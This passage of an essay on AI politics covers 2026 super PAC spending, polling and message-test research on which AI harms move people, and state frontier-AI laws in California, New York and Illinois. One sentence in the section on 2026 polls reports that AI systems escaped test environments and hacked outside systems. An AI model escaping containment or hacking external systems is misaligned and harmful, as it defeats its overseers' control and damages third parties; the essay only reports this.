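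A group can honestly fear extinction and also want to protect children, but pursuing both goals creates a practical problem. One of the institute's advertisements ends with the slogan "Regulate AI", which could refer to a chatbot age limit or an audit of a frontier model. The institute's lobbyists therefore could not truthfully tell a legislator that viewers who called had asked for the audit.

### The charge of manufactured support

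Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public about AI as "propaganda" fueled by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. Dark money is political spending by groups that do not name their donors.

In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, to find out whether Musk was behind them. They included Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, which both said Musk did not fund them. Encode's Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had served the subpoena at his home, and that OpenAI also demanded documents about SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's legal brief on Musk's side had raised fair questions about its funding. The brief may be a good reason to ask about Musk's money, but it hardly justifies demanding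 Encode's documents about a state bill.

When safety groups answer that they disclose their funding, they are only partly right. Transformer pointed out in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Public First Action demands transparency from AI companies while sending anonymous donors' money to super PACs. The lead super PAC of Leading the Future, the industry network, names its donors. The network also has a secretive nonprofit, Build American AI, but Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit channeling money into super PACs at the time. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, told Transformer the arrangement seemed "pretty standard".

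Another reply is that the industry spends more. It has raised more for its super PACs, but the difference in election spending is modest. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million in direct spending by pro-AI groups as of late October. Public First's two partisan super PACs had reported about $26.4 million by the start of December, according to Transformer and its *Defending Our Values PAC*. These totals exclude the companies' own lobbying, which a nonprofit would struggle to match.

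Independent polls are a better answer. Rouhandeh cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. In an NBC News poll, voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the federal immigration police. An $8 million campaign in five states could not have produced these national results. But the polls show only that people are worried, not that any particular group speaks for them.

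Anton Leicht accepts that the worry is real, but fears that safety groups will waste it by trying to organize it. He argues that a politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about the larger number of people who probably feel the same way. If one in 100 people who share a view normally calls a senator about it, 5,000 calls suggest 500,000 people. If an advocacy group recruits one in five of its sympathizers to call, the same 5,000 calls suggest only 25,000. Once senators know that some callers were recruited, they may discount all the calls, including those from parents who have never heard of the group.

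Leicht thinks the campaign against the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He also says Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety money and dismissing advice they could link to its major funders. That supports his claim about experts, but it does not show that officials dismissed ordinary voters. His explanation fits the 2025 calls to senators poorly, because Mike Davis openly asked Steve Bannon's audience to make them, and supporters of the ban failed to discredit them. Senators may tolerate organizing by someone whose audience and motives they know. Advertisements would be easier to attack if their donors were unnamed and the group behind them cared mainly about a different issue.

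### Wins and losses in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Most of it went to primaries. These are some of the races where the sums and results are clear:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
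| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission, from Leading the Future's network, and a pro-data-center super PAC spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future's network spent about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First's spent $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future's network spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance planned advertisements against him | Flint conceded |
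| Nebraska, Senate | Public First's network spent about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, so his primary was the closest thing to a direct contest over frontier oversight. But Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged after winning to pursue the same AI rules, Fortune (2026) reported. The industry therefore defeated Bores but not his policy. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Fortune that Public First had also failed, because it wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

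Calvin argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that a backlash against the industry's attacks had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but Public First's $15 million is an equally good explanation. The same article reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate. Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (2026) reports that the groups behind that March spending mostly lost.

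Graham's 4.4-point defeat doesn't show that industry money backfires, because it is consistent with advertising that gained her two points, cost her two points or did nothing. The money may have hurt her, since her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats also had a good year, winning control of Congress, and anger at data centers affected several races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Most Republicans in the closest races lost whether their money came from Leading the Future or Public First, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

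Victories are no easier to interpret. In Nebraska, the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent, about 50 times what Public First's network spent for Ricketts. Super PACs can also improve their records by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

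A better test would compare similar districts with and without the advertisements, and ask voters in both about the candidates and about AI. It would still miss the effect on politicians who keep quiet about AI to avoid being attacked. In September, Common Dreams quoted a complaint that candidates were avoiding the subject of AI for fear of the industry's attack ads. Two weeks later, Representative Greg Casar said in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) that progressives were succeeding in making a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the election, which it can use to frighten or reward members of the next Congress.

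### Whether the money scares off allies

Leading the Future spent more on opposing the co-author of a frontier AI law than on any other fight. As Leicht has warned, that might lead unions and parents' groups to keep their distance from frontier-safety allies.

So far, prominent child-safety campaigners have not behaved that way. Garcia endorsed the Future of Life Institute's campaign about six months after Leading the Future launched. Common Sense Media signed the September Senate letter on catastrophic risk three months after Bores lost. According to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026), Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules.

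Unions are harder to judge. None signed the September letter, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether the reason was fear of a super PAC or the building trades' interest in data centers. Minutes or emails showing that a union had agreed to sign and then withdrew after an industry threat would support Leicht's warning.

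## Does worry about present harms carry over to catastrophic risk?

Advertisements about children and jobs can make people angrier at AI companies without making them want audits of frontier models. Whether the ads do more than anger people depends on three things that researchers can measure separately: which harms move people to act, whether hearing about one risk makes people worry less about another, and whether someone who joins a campaign over one harm later supports rules on another. There is decent evidence on which harms move people to act. Nearly all the evidence on whether one risk reduces worry about another concerns the effect of extinction warnings on worry about present harms, although frontier-safety groups have more reason to fear that attention to present harms reduces worry about extinction. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who join over one harm go on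 to support rules on another, and the case for an alliance depends most on that.

### What moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

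Each person saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. The test used this format because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks. In total, messages were shown 63,780 times, or about 3,540 times each.

The simplest score for such a test is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it was shown. If everyone chose at random, each message would be picked as best and as worst about 886 times each, and would score zero. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score 600 divided by 3,540, or about 0.17.

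Messages about jobs scored highest. The three about children also did very well, all about equally. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says this was true "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk was worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

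The result for weapons is somewhat encouraging for frontier-safety groups. Frontier oversight is largely about preventing mass-casualty attacks, so these groups have a message that scores higher than extinction and appeals to Republican voters, although Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that international tensions raised its score.

These scores are relative. Every "best" has a matching "worst", so at least one theme must score above zero and another below it, whether all 18 messages would prompt people to call or none would. The ranking also covers only the themes in the test. Travis M. compared 16 concerns in *What's scaring people about AI?*, and the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, none of which was a theme in the message test.

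Three sentences are also not much to judge a theme by. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Better writing might also have improved the result for existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

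They give three psychological reasons why extinction does poorly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They admit having no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply in the case of AI. The third is also in some tension with Travis M.'s study, in which 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

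Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion even though no viewer had lived through a full nuclear war. The paper responds that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but it also suggests that a serious AI accident could make catastrophic risk much easier to campaign on.

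Trippenbach and Scala both work for the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in the result. In announcing an earlier survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation said it uses media and data to "create urgency and encourage action". It wants to reach the public through everyday concerns, so a finding that those concerns work best supports its approach. This is a good reason to want a second test from someone else.

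In March 2026, the British research group Social Change Lab published an experiment that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. In its proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek grants, the group had planned to measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

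Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, followed by jobs (58) and relationships (38). Human extinction scored lowest, at 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is scaled to the highest score, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of people were ready to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign.

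The lab's founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, so it is used to thinking about environmental campaigns. This background probably didn't affect the result much, because the lab registered its plans in advance and assigned people at random.

Extinction was a poor recruiting message in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so that finding seems fairly safe. The tests can't show which harm makes the best message, because the American one had no environmental message and the British one had no separate category for children, though child safety is the issue that has had the most success in American legislatures. Environmental harm would also be an awkward theme for this alliance, because the obvious remedy is to build fewer data centers, which the building trades oppose.

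Jobs may be a weaker issue than the American ranking suggests. Seismic's five-country survey found slightly more concern about AI replacing human relationships (60%) than about mass unemployment (57%), the reverse of the order in the British trial. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a threat to them as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Polls of what people worry about are therefore a poor guide to what they will act on.

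### What people do after they say they will

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* shows how weakly opinions can translate into action. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants saw a fictional politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and the rest saw no statement.

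Of the three statements, the pessimistic one, which warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions, is closest to what a union might say. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% among those who saw no statement. It had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5.

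Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Part of the gap may have come from the polling company, which made the researchers put the link at the end of the survey. Still, a campaign can expect far fewer people to sign than say they will.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their views on policy. A single message is much weaker than a weekly campaign, and a lot had happened in between, including a US presidential election. But parents who see one advertisement about chatbots in February may well have forgotten it by the time a frontier bill comes to a vote in May.

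### Does one worry push out another?

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a claim about public attention, so researchers can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did so in 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and 1,500 were British.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious each harm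 would be.

The table shows how people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group. The experiments tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few results will look significant by chance. "Clear" means the result was still significant after a correction for this.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
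| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, no effect |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no effect |

The only result that supports the charge that existential risk distracts from present harms is the drop of 0.42, and the third experiment, the largest with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. At least in individuals, concern about both kinds of harm seems able to grow at the same time. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

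These experiments measured what people thought after reading headlines for a few minutes. They could not show whether years of coverage would have the same effect, or how coverage affects a legislature's agenda or a foundation's budget. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take the experiments as evidence that extinction talk does not distract individuals from present harms, but leave open whether it affects funding, regulation and the political agenda.

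Polling from 2023 allows a rough check on this. After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction that May, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a 10-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. But that autumn, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% thought first of human survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Those figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked. The warnings had convinced some people that AI was dangerous, but everyday matters were still more often the first thing people thought of.

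Google search data from the same period are also mostly reassuring. Searches for algorithmic bias, copyright and several critics of AI's present harms rose after the burst of coverage of extinction risk. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no detectable effect on searches for most of these topics. Copyright was an exception: more searches for existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer copyright searches than would otherwise be expected, though the model could not exclude other explanations.

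Groups working on present harms also kept receiving money. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these grants rule out only an immediate loss of support.

### What chatbot stories do to fear of extinction

Frontier-safety groups worry that stories about teenagers and chatbots use up the attention that catastrophic risk needs. Hoes and Gilardi set out to test the opposite charge, that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms, and they draw no conclusion about this one. But their experiments allow the comparison, because the group that read about immediate harms also rated existential risks. The data are public, so someone could estimate the effect without recruiting participants. The estimate would be only a first approximation,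 because the headlines about immediate harms did not center on children's chatbots.

In the experiments, people's ratings of existential and immediate risks also formed two distinct clusters in a statistical analysis. If both had come from a single general dread of AI, anything that increased the dread would increase both. The two clusters could still be related, but campaigners cannot assume that raising worry about one kind of risk will raise worry about the other.

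Search data contain one hint of carry-over. Trippenbach and colleagues plotted worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. The chatbot deaths produced large peaks in searches for "AI suicide", and the largest, in August 2025, came with the first real rise in searches for "AI regulation". Earlier events that mattered greatly to frontier-safety groups, such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, produced no such rise.

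Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that August. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the suicide coverage. If they are right, a few people who looked for news about a teenager's death went on to read about AI extinction, which is the carry-over an alliance would want. But other AI news that month could have caused both peaks, and the rise in extinction searches was tiny by comparison. The data show no sign that the chatbot stories reduced interest in extinction.

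### Has fear of losing control held steady or collapsed?

Advocates disagree about whether public concern about losing control of AI has lasted. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60%. Other advocates of present-harm campaigns claim that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both claims rely on Seismic's 2025 survey. If concern really fell by almost half while warnings about extinction were widely covered in the news, direct campaigning on catastrophic risk would look counterproductive.

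The apparent fall in concern probably comes from comparing different kinds of question. Seismic did not list a fall among the main findings when it announced its survey, and two of its staff wrote a few months later that concern was stable. Such comparisons usually start from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which a British government body commissioned in October 2023. It covered nine countries, while Seismic's survey covered four of those and Poland.

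The wording of the question matters even more than the country. CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, another of the centre's 2023 surveys, asked Britons to pick out the biggest risks instead of rating each one. In the summer of 2025, the American polling firm Verasight asked each of 1,509 people two similar questions, and reported the answers in *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* and *People worry AI could dominate humans*.

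| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CDEI, nine countries, 2023 | Does losing control of AI worry you? | Over half said yes in nearly all countries |
| CDEI, Britain, 2023 | Which risks are the biggest? | 34% chose losing control |
| Verasight, United States, 2025 | How concerned are you about losing human oversight? | 85% at least somewhat; 58% very or extremely |
| Verasight, United States, 2025 | How concerned are you about AI dominating humans? | 69% at least somewhat; 41% very or extremely |

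The surveys in the first two rows date from the same year, but someone comparing them could conclude that concern had collapsed. The Verasight results range from 41% to 85% among the same people in the same week. A difference between 67% and 36% could likewise easily arise without anyone changing their mind.

The claim of a steady 60% describes the level of concern better than the trend. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, found that an average of 61.6% of people expressed concern about superintelligence and loss of control when asked directly, across 12 questions in 10 countries. But an average over different questions and countries can't show whether concern rose or fell, which requires asking similar people the same question repeatedly. Rethink Priorities, which has tracked Americans' worry about AI in general since 2023, found that it had been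 rising by early 2025, although a majority still worried only a little.

Averages like these are also a poor way to rank harms. In Ready Research's database, concern about job displacement averages 42.3%, well below concern about losing control, even though messages about jobs easily outperformed messages about extinction in both message tests. The jobs average comes from only three questions in two countries.

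Agreement with the extinction statement depends just as much on the details of the poll. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll. In the nine-country survey three months later, agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, so agreement in the United States was at most 56%. Americans had probably not changed their minds by October. The earlier poll covered only voters, and the two polls may have given undecided people different answer options. Few people in any of the nine countries disagreed with the statement, so most of those who did not agree were presumably neutral or unsure.

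### Polls from 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems escaped test environments and hacked outside systems. This was the first good chance to see whether an incident involving frontier AI changes public opinion, but no pollster seems to have asked the same question about losing control of AI before and after it.

By June, AI in general ranked higher among people's worries than it had a year before. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported a poll by Public First (the polling firm, not the political network) in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. That poll covered many more countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable. The same month, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial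 Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reported that 69.5% of Americans expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

The most useful 2026 poll for frontier-safety groups is JUST Capital's, which asked Americans who support a pause in AI development what they most wanted the pause to address. Only 20% said AI safety, while 21% said data privacy and security and 16% said accuracy and reliability.

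Even some of that fifth may not be thinking of frontier risk. The pollster's category covers "AI safety, the risk of losing control, or AI causing harm", so it would include a mother whose only concern is what a chatbot might tell her son. The poll was also out by August, too early to reflect most, and possibly any, of the news about the incidents.

CNN's September poll came after the summer's incidents, but it covered AI's growth in general, so its results don't distinguish fear of an escaped system from fear of unemployment. A pollster who repeated Verasight's two questions today could at least show whether the incidents made Americans more afraid of losing control of AI than they were in 2025.

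### Will people recruited over one harm support rules on another?

The best evidence would come from following people who joined a campaign over chatbots or jobs and later had a chance to support frontier oversight, but no published study appears to have done this. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favor starting with everyday harms, acknowledge that carry-over is "not automatic". They base their hope on an analogy with environmentalism, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into a single cause, but they call the analogy a heuristic, not a prediction.

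Environmentalism had some advantages, though. Someone who joined to save a river could see that the same factories polluted the air. A parent who wants an age limit on companion chatbots will find it harder to connect that concern to biological weapons, even if the same company is responsible for both.

Some people already worry about both. Seismic's researchers sorted their respondents into 20 groups by attitude, and one of the most politically active, which they named "World Guardians", worries about nearly everything. Of this group, 57% worry about AI decisions in warfare, 54% about AI decisions in politics and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. They vote, sign petitions and want more regulation. Frontier-safety groups could recruit them through almost any issue, but this would not show that one worry leads to another, because they had several of these worries before anyone campaigned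 to them. A harder test is whether a parent who had never thought about AI until her daughter started confiding in a chatbot would come to worry about catastrophic risk too.

An experiment could answer the question at modest cost. A child-safety group could randomly choose half of a large list of parents and invite them to join its chatbot campaign. Six months later, it would ask everyone on the list to write to a senator in favor of auditing frontier models for catastrophic risk, and count the letters. If 4% of the uninvited parents wrote, the group would need about 1,900 parents in each half to detect a rise to 6% among those invited, and more if many ignored the invitation to join the campaign. Random assignment would also put about as many World Guardians in each half, so they wouldn't distort the comparison. If the invited half wrote fewer letters, that would suggest that people feel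 they have done their part.

Such a test would still leave out the leaders. Common Sense Media did not need every supporter to fear a rogue AI before it signed the September letter on catastrophic risk. Alex McCoy's version of the alliance, in which organized groups put their power behind a shared bill, could work even if the experiment found no carry-over. But the alliance would then be more fragile, because legislators may find out that the groups' members care about only half of the bill.

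Frontier-safety groups could also try to make catastrophic risk feel personal, rather than wait for parents to become concerned about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a short story about their own lives after an unfamiliar event. The event was a cyberattack on satellites in one experiment and a cut in science funding that delayed a medical appointment by 14 months in another. People who wrote such stories felt closer to the issue than people who read an expert's account, by nearly the same amount in both experiments (0.38 and 0.36 standard deviations).

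On policy, their support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's account, but their support for science funding rose by only 0.16. The gain for science funding was not statistically distinguishable from zero when the comparison was with people who had written about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarizing. People who knew little about the subject generally changed their views the most.

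Neither experiment was about AI risk, but the satellite attack is fairly close to what frontier-safety groups worry about, in that it is technical, nobody has lived through it, and most people have no fixed opinion on it. People may not be able to imagine human extinction in any useful way, but they can imagine a week in which their phones have no signal and the pharmacy can't fill their prescriptions. If an AI-assisted attack could cause such a week, a campaign could describe it to them without first interesting them in chatbots.

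## Do laws on present harms help or delay frontier laws?

Surveys and experiments found little sign that worry about one kind of AI harm reduces worry about another. But one issue could still crowd out another in a legislature by taking its attention, time or place in a bill. Sessions end on a fixed date, party leaders control which bills reach the floor, and a governor who has just annoyed an industry may not want to do it again soon.

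If laws on chatbots and workplaces crowd out frontier laws, legislatures that pass many of them should pass frontier laws later, or pass weaker ones. If they help, frontier bills should gain votes, clauses or lobbying from present-harm groups. The bills may also have little effect on one another, with each succeeding or failing on its own provisions.

### California in 2025

California's legislature sent Governor Newsom four relevant bills in one session. In late September 2025 he signed SB 53, the frontier law. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, the milder of two chatbot bills, and vetoed both AB 1064, the stricter one, and SB 7, the bill on management by algorithm. All four passed both houses, so none kept another from getting a vote. Any competition between them must have come during the bargaining over amendments or in the governor's office.

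Newsom may have vetoed AB 1064 and SB 7 to offset the new duties he had just imposed on frontier companies through SB 53. In that case, the frontier bill led to the defeat of the other two, rather than the reverse. His stated reasons don't suggest this. He praised SB 53 for protecting the public while letting the industry thrive, and he objected to the other bills because their restrictions were too broad. But governors seldom admit to political trades in veto messages, so this is weak evidence.

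Both veto messages also cited a milder measure on the same subject. The AB 1064 message cited SB 243, which Newsom offered as a framework for another bill in 2026, and the SB 7 message cited the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules. These were the session's clearest cases of one measure displacing another, and in each case both measures served the same cause. A weak chatbot law, for example, gave the governor a reason to veto a strong one. Frontier-safety groups should perhaps worry less about chatbot laws than about weak frontier laws. A future governor could cite SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, as a reason to veto a bill that requires audits.

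Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media, which sponsored it, did not blame SB 53 for their loss either. Both blamed industry lobbying. Having just lost, they probably would not have kept quiet about a trade between the two bills merely to avoid offending Encode, which sponsored SB 53 and supported AB 1064.

Both camps wanted independent audits, so audits are the best place to look for a trade over bill text. SB 53, the frontier bill, did not include third-party evaluation at first. Legislators added it in July 2025 and later removed it from the final text, according to CSIS's comparison of frontier laws. AB 1064, a children's bill in the same session, had already lost its audits by that July. Since neither bill ended up with audits, both causes seem to have met resistance to audits, rather than one losing them so that the other could have them.

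SB 53 also had support from an expert report, independent of parents and unions. Newsom commissioned the report when he vetoed SB 1047, the earlier frontier bill, to advise on what California should do instead. It came out in June 2025 and, according to CSIS, emphasized transparency and proposed third-party evaluations. Three months later, Newsom received SB 53, which delivered most of the transparency. A veto would have been awkward because the bill followed advice he had asked for. Anton Leicht thinks frontier rules should come about this way, with specialists working out the details away from a mass campaign.

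In all three areas, Newsom vetoed one bill and signed a successor about a year later.

| Subject | Vetoed | Signed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | The requirement to be able to shut a model down disappeared, and disclosure became the main duty |
| Children's chatbots | AB 1064 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) | Risk assessments and independent audits, which AB 1064 had lost before the veto, came back |
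| Management by software | SB 7 (2025) | SB 947 (2026) | Human oversight of firings survived |

After losing, the child-safety groups came back with more than they had before, while the frontier-safety groups got less than they had first asked for, probably because the parents were much stronger. The child-safety groups' gain did not hurt SB 53, which had lost its audit requirement a year earlier, but it did not lead to frontier audits either. On this evidence, the two campaigns in California were mostly separate, with Encode as the main link between them.

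### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have the other two state frontier laws. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. They differ mainly in whether someone outside the company must check its work.

| Law | Signed | Independent audits | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Yes |
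| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Optional, on the same terms | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Required | Yes |

New York enacted laws on present harms in 2025 and still enacted RAISE at the end of that year. The state's 2025 budget required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and tell users they are not human. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed two laws backed by the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, one on synthetic performers in advertising and the other on replicas of dead performers. She signed RAISE later that month.

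Parents directly helped the campaign for RAISE, a frontier law. While Governor Hochul was negotiating changes to the bill, more than 150 parents asked her to sign it as it stood, The Verge reported. ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organized their letter, and some of the parents had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media. RAISE has no rules on companion chatbots, so it offered the parents' own cause almost nothing. By asking for it while Hochul was still deciding, they did more than most signers of the 2025 letters against preemption.

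The parents did not get what they asked for. The final law is much closer to SB 53 than the original bill was. The original bill required outside evaluations, a requirement that met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", and the final law does not. The parents may have stopped Hochul from weakening the bill further, but confirming that would require seeing her office's successive drafts.

Illinois is harder to explain because its legislators kept the outside audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, counts the Illinois bill, SB 315, as approved, with mandatory audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

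This happened in a busy year for chatbot bills. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August. The strongest state frontier law passed amid these bills, which is evidence against the idea that they use up legislators' appetite for regulating AI. But rising interest in AI might explain both the bills and the law, and the evidence comes from only one state.

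Organizations in Illinois register their positions on bills by filing public witness slips, so it should be easy to check whether child-safety groups and unions worked for SB 315. If the groups that filed slips for the state's chatbot and workplace bills also filed them for SB 315, that would suggest mutual help. If they filed only for their own bills, Illinois would look more like California.

The many chatbot bills could also help frontier oversight indirectly. Ambrose, who writes for a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, warns that the bills may leave companies with a patchwork of conflicting rules. Companies that want to avoid this have a reason to accept something like Leicht's proposed bargain, but the leading federal bills no longer offer them relief from state laws.

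### The letter of September 16

The most direct evidence on whether present-harm groups will ask for frontier rules is a letter that 20 organizations sent to the Senate on September 16, 2026. According to the text from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the signers wanted three things in any federal framework:

1. The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
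2. Independent evaluators should have to examine models before companies deploy them, including for use inside the company.
3. States should remain free to add stronger rules.

The signers called these demands a "minimum threshold" and only then mentioned other measures that deserve attention, "from whistleblower protections to additional child chatbot safety requirements". Common Sense Media therefore signed a text in which its main cause came second. So did the Institute for Family Studies, which belongs to a conservative coalition formed largely around child safety, and Design It For Us, a youth campaign for safer online platforms.

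Most of the other signers were frontier-safety groups, organizations that belong to both camps, or general consumer and democracy groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. No union or artists' organization signed. Neither did Fairplay or ParentsTogether Action, despite the latter's letter on RAISE. The individual signers were mostly AI safety people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction.

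Leicht had predicted that present-harm groups would not use their influence on frontier risk when a narrower bill already served their members. The letter contradicts a blunter version of this prediction, that such groups would not back frontier demands at all, but it barely tests the prediction as stated. Common Sense Media did not have to give anything up, because the letter set out principles and named no bill, not even the one on which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were then seeking a vote. It also did not have to choose between causes, because its own issue was already making progress in Congress. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills on children's online safety and chatbots in August.

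The fact that the letter mentions chatbots second may not mean much either, since a letter about frontier standards would naturally put those first. It would mean more if Common Sense Media asked for a frontier audit clause in a letter about children, or told senators that a chatbot bill without such a clause was not good enough.

The unions' absence fits Leicht's view better, though the organizers may never have asked them. The September letter therefore supports his prediction for labor and artists, but is weak evidence against it for child-safety campaigners.

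### Three bills in December

The three frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues took seriously in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

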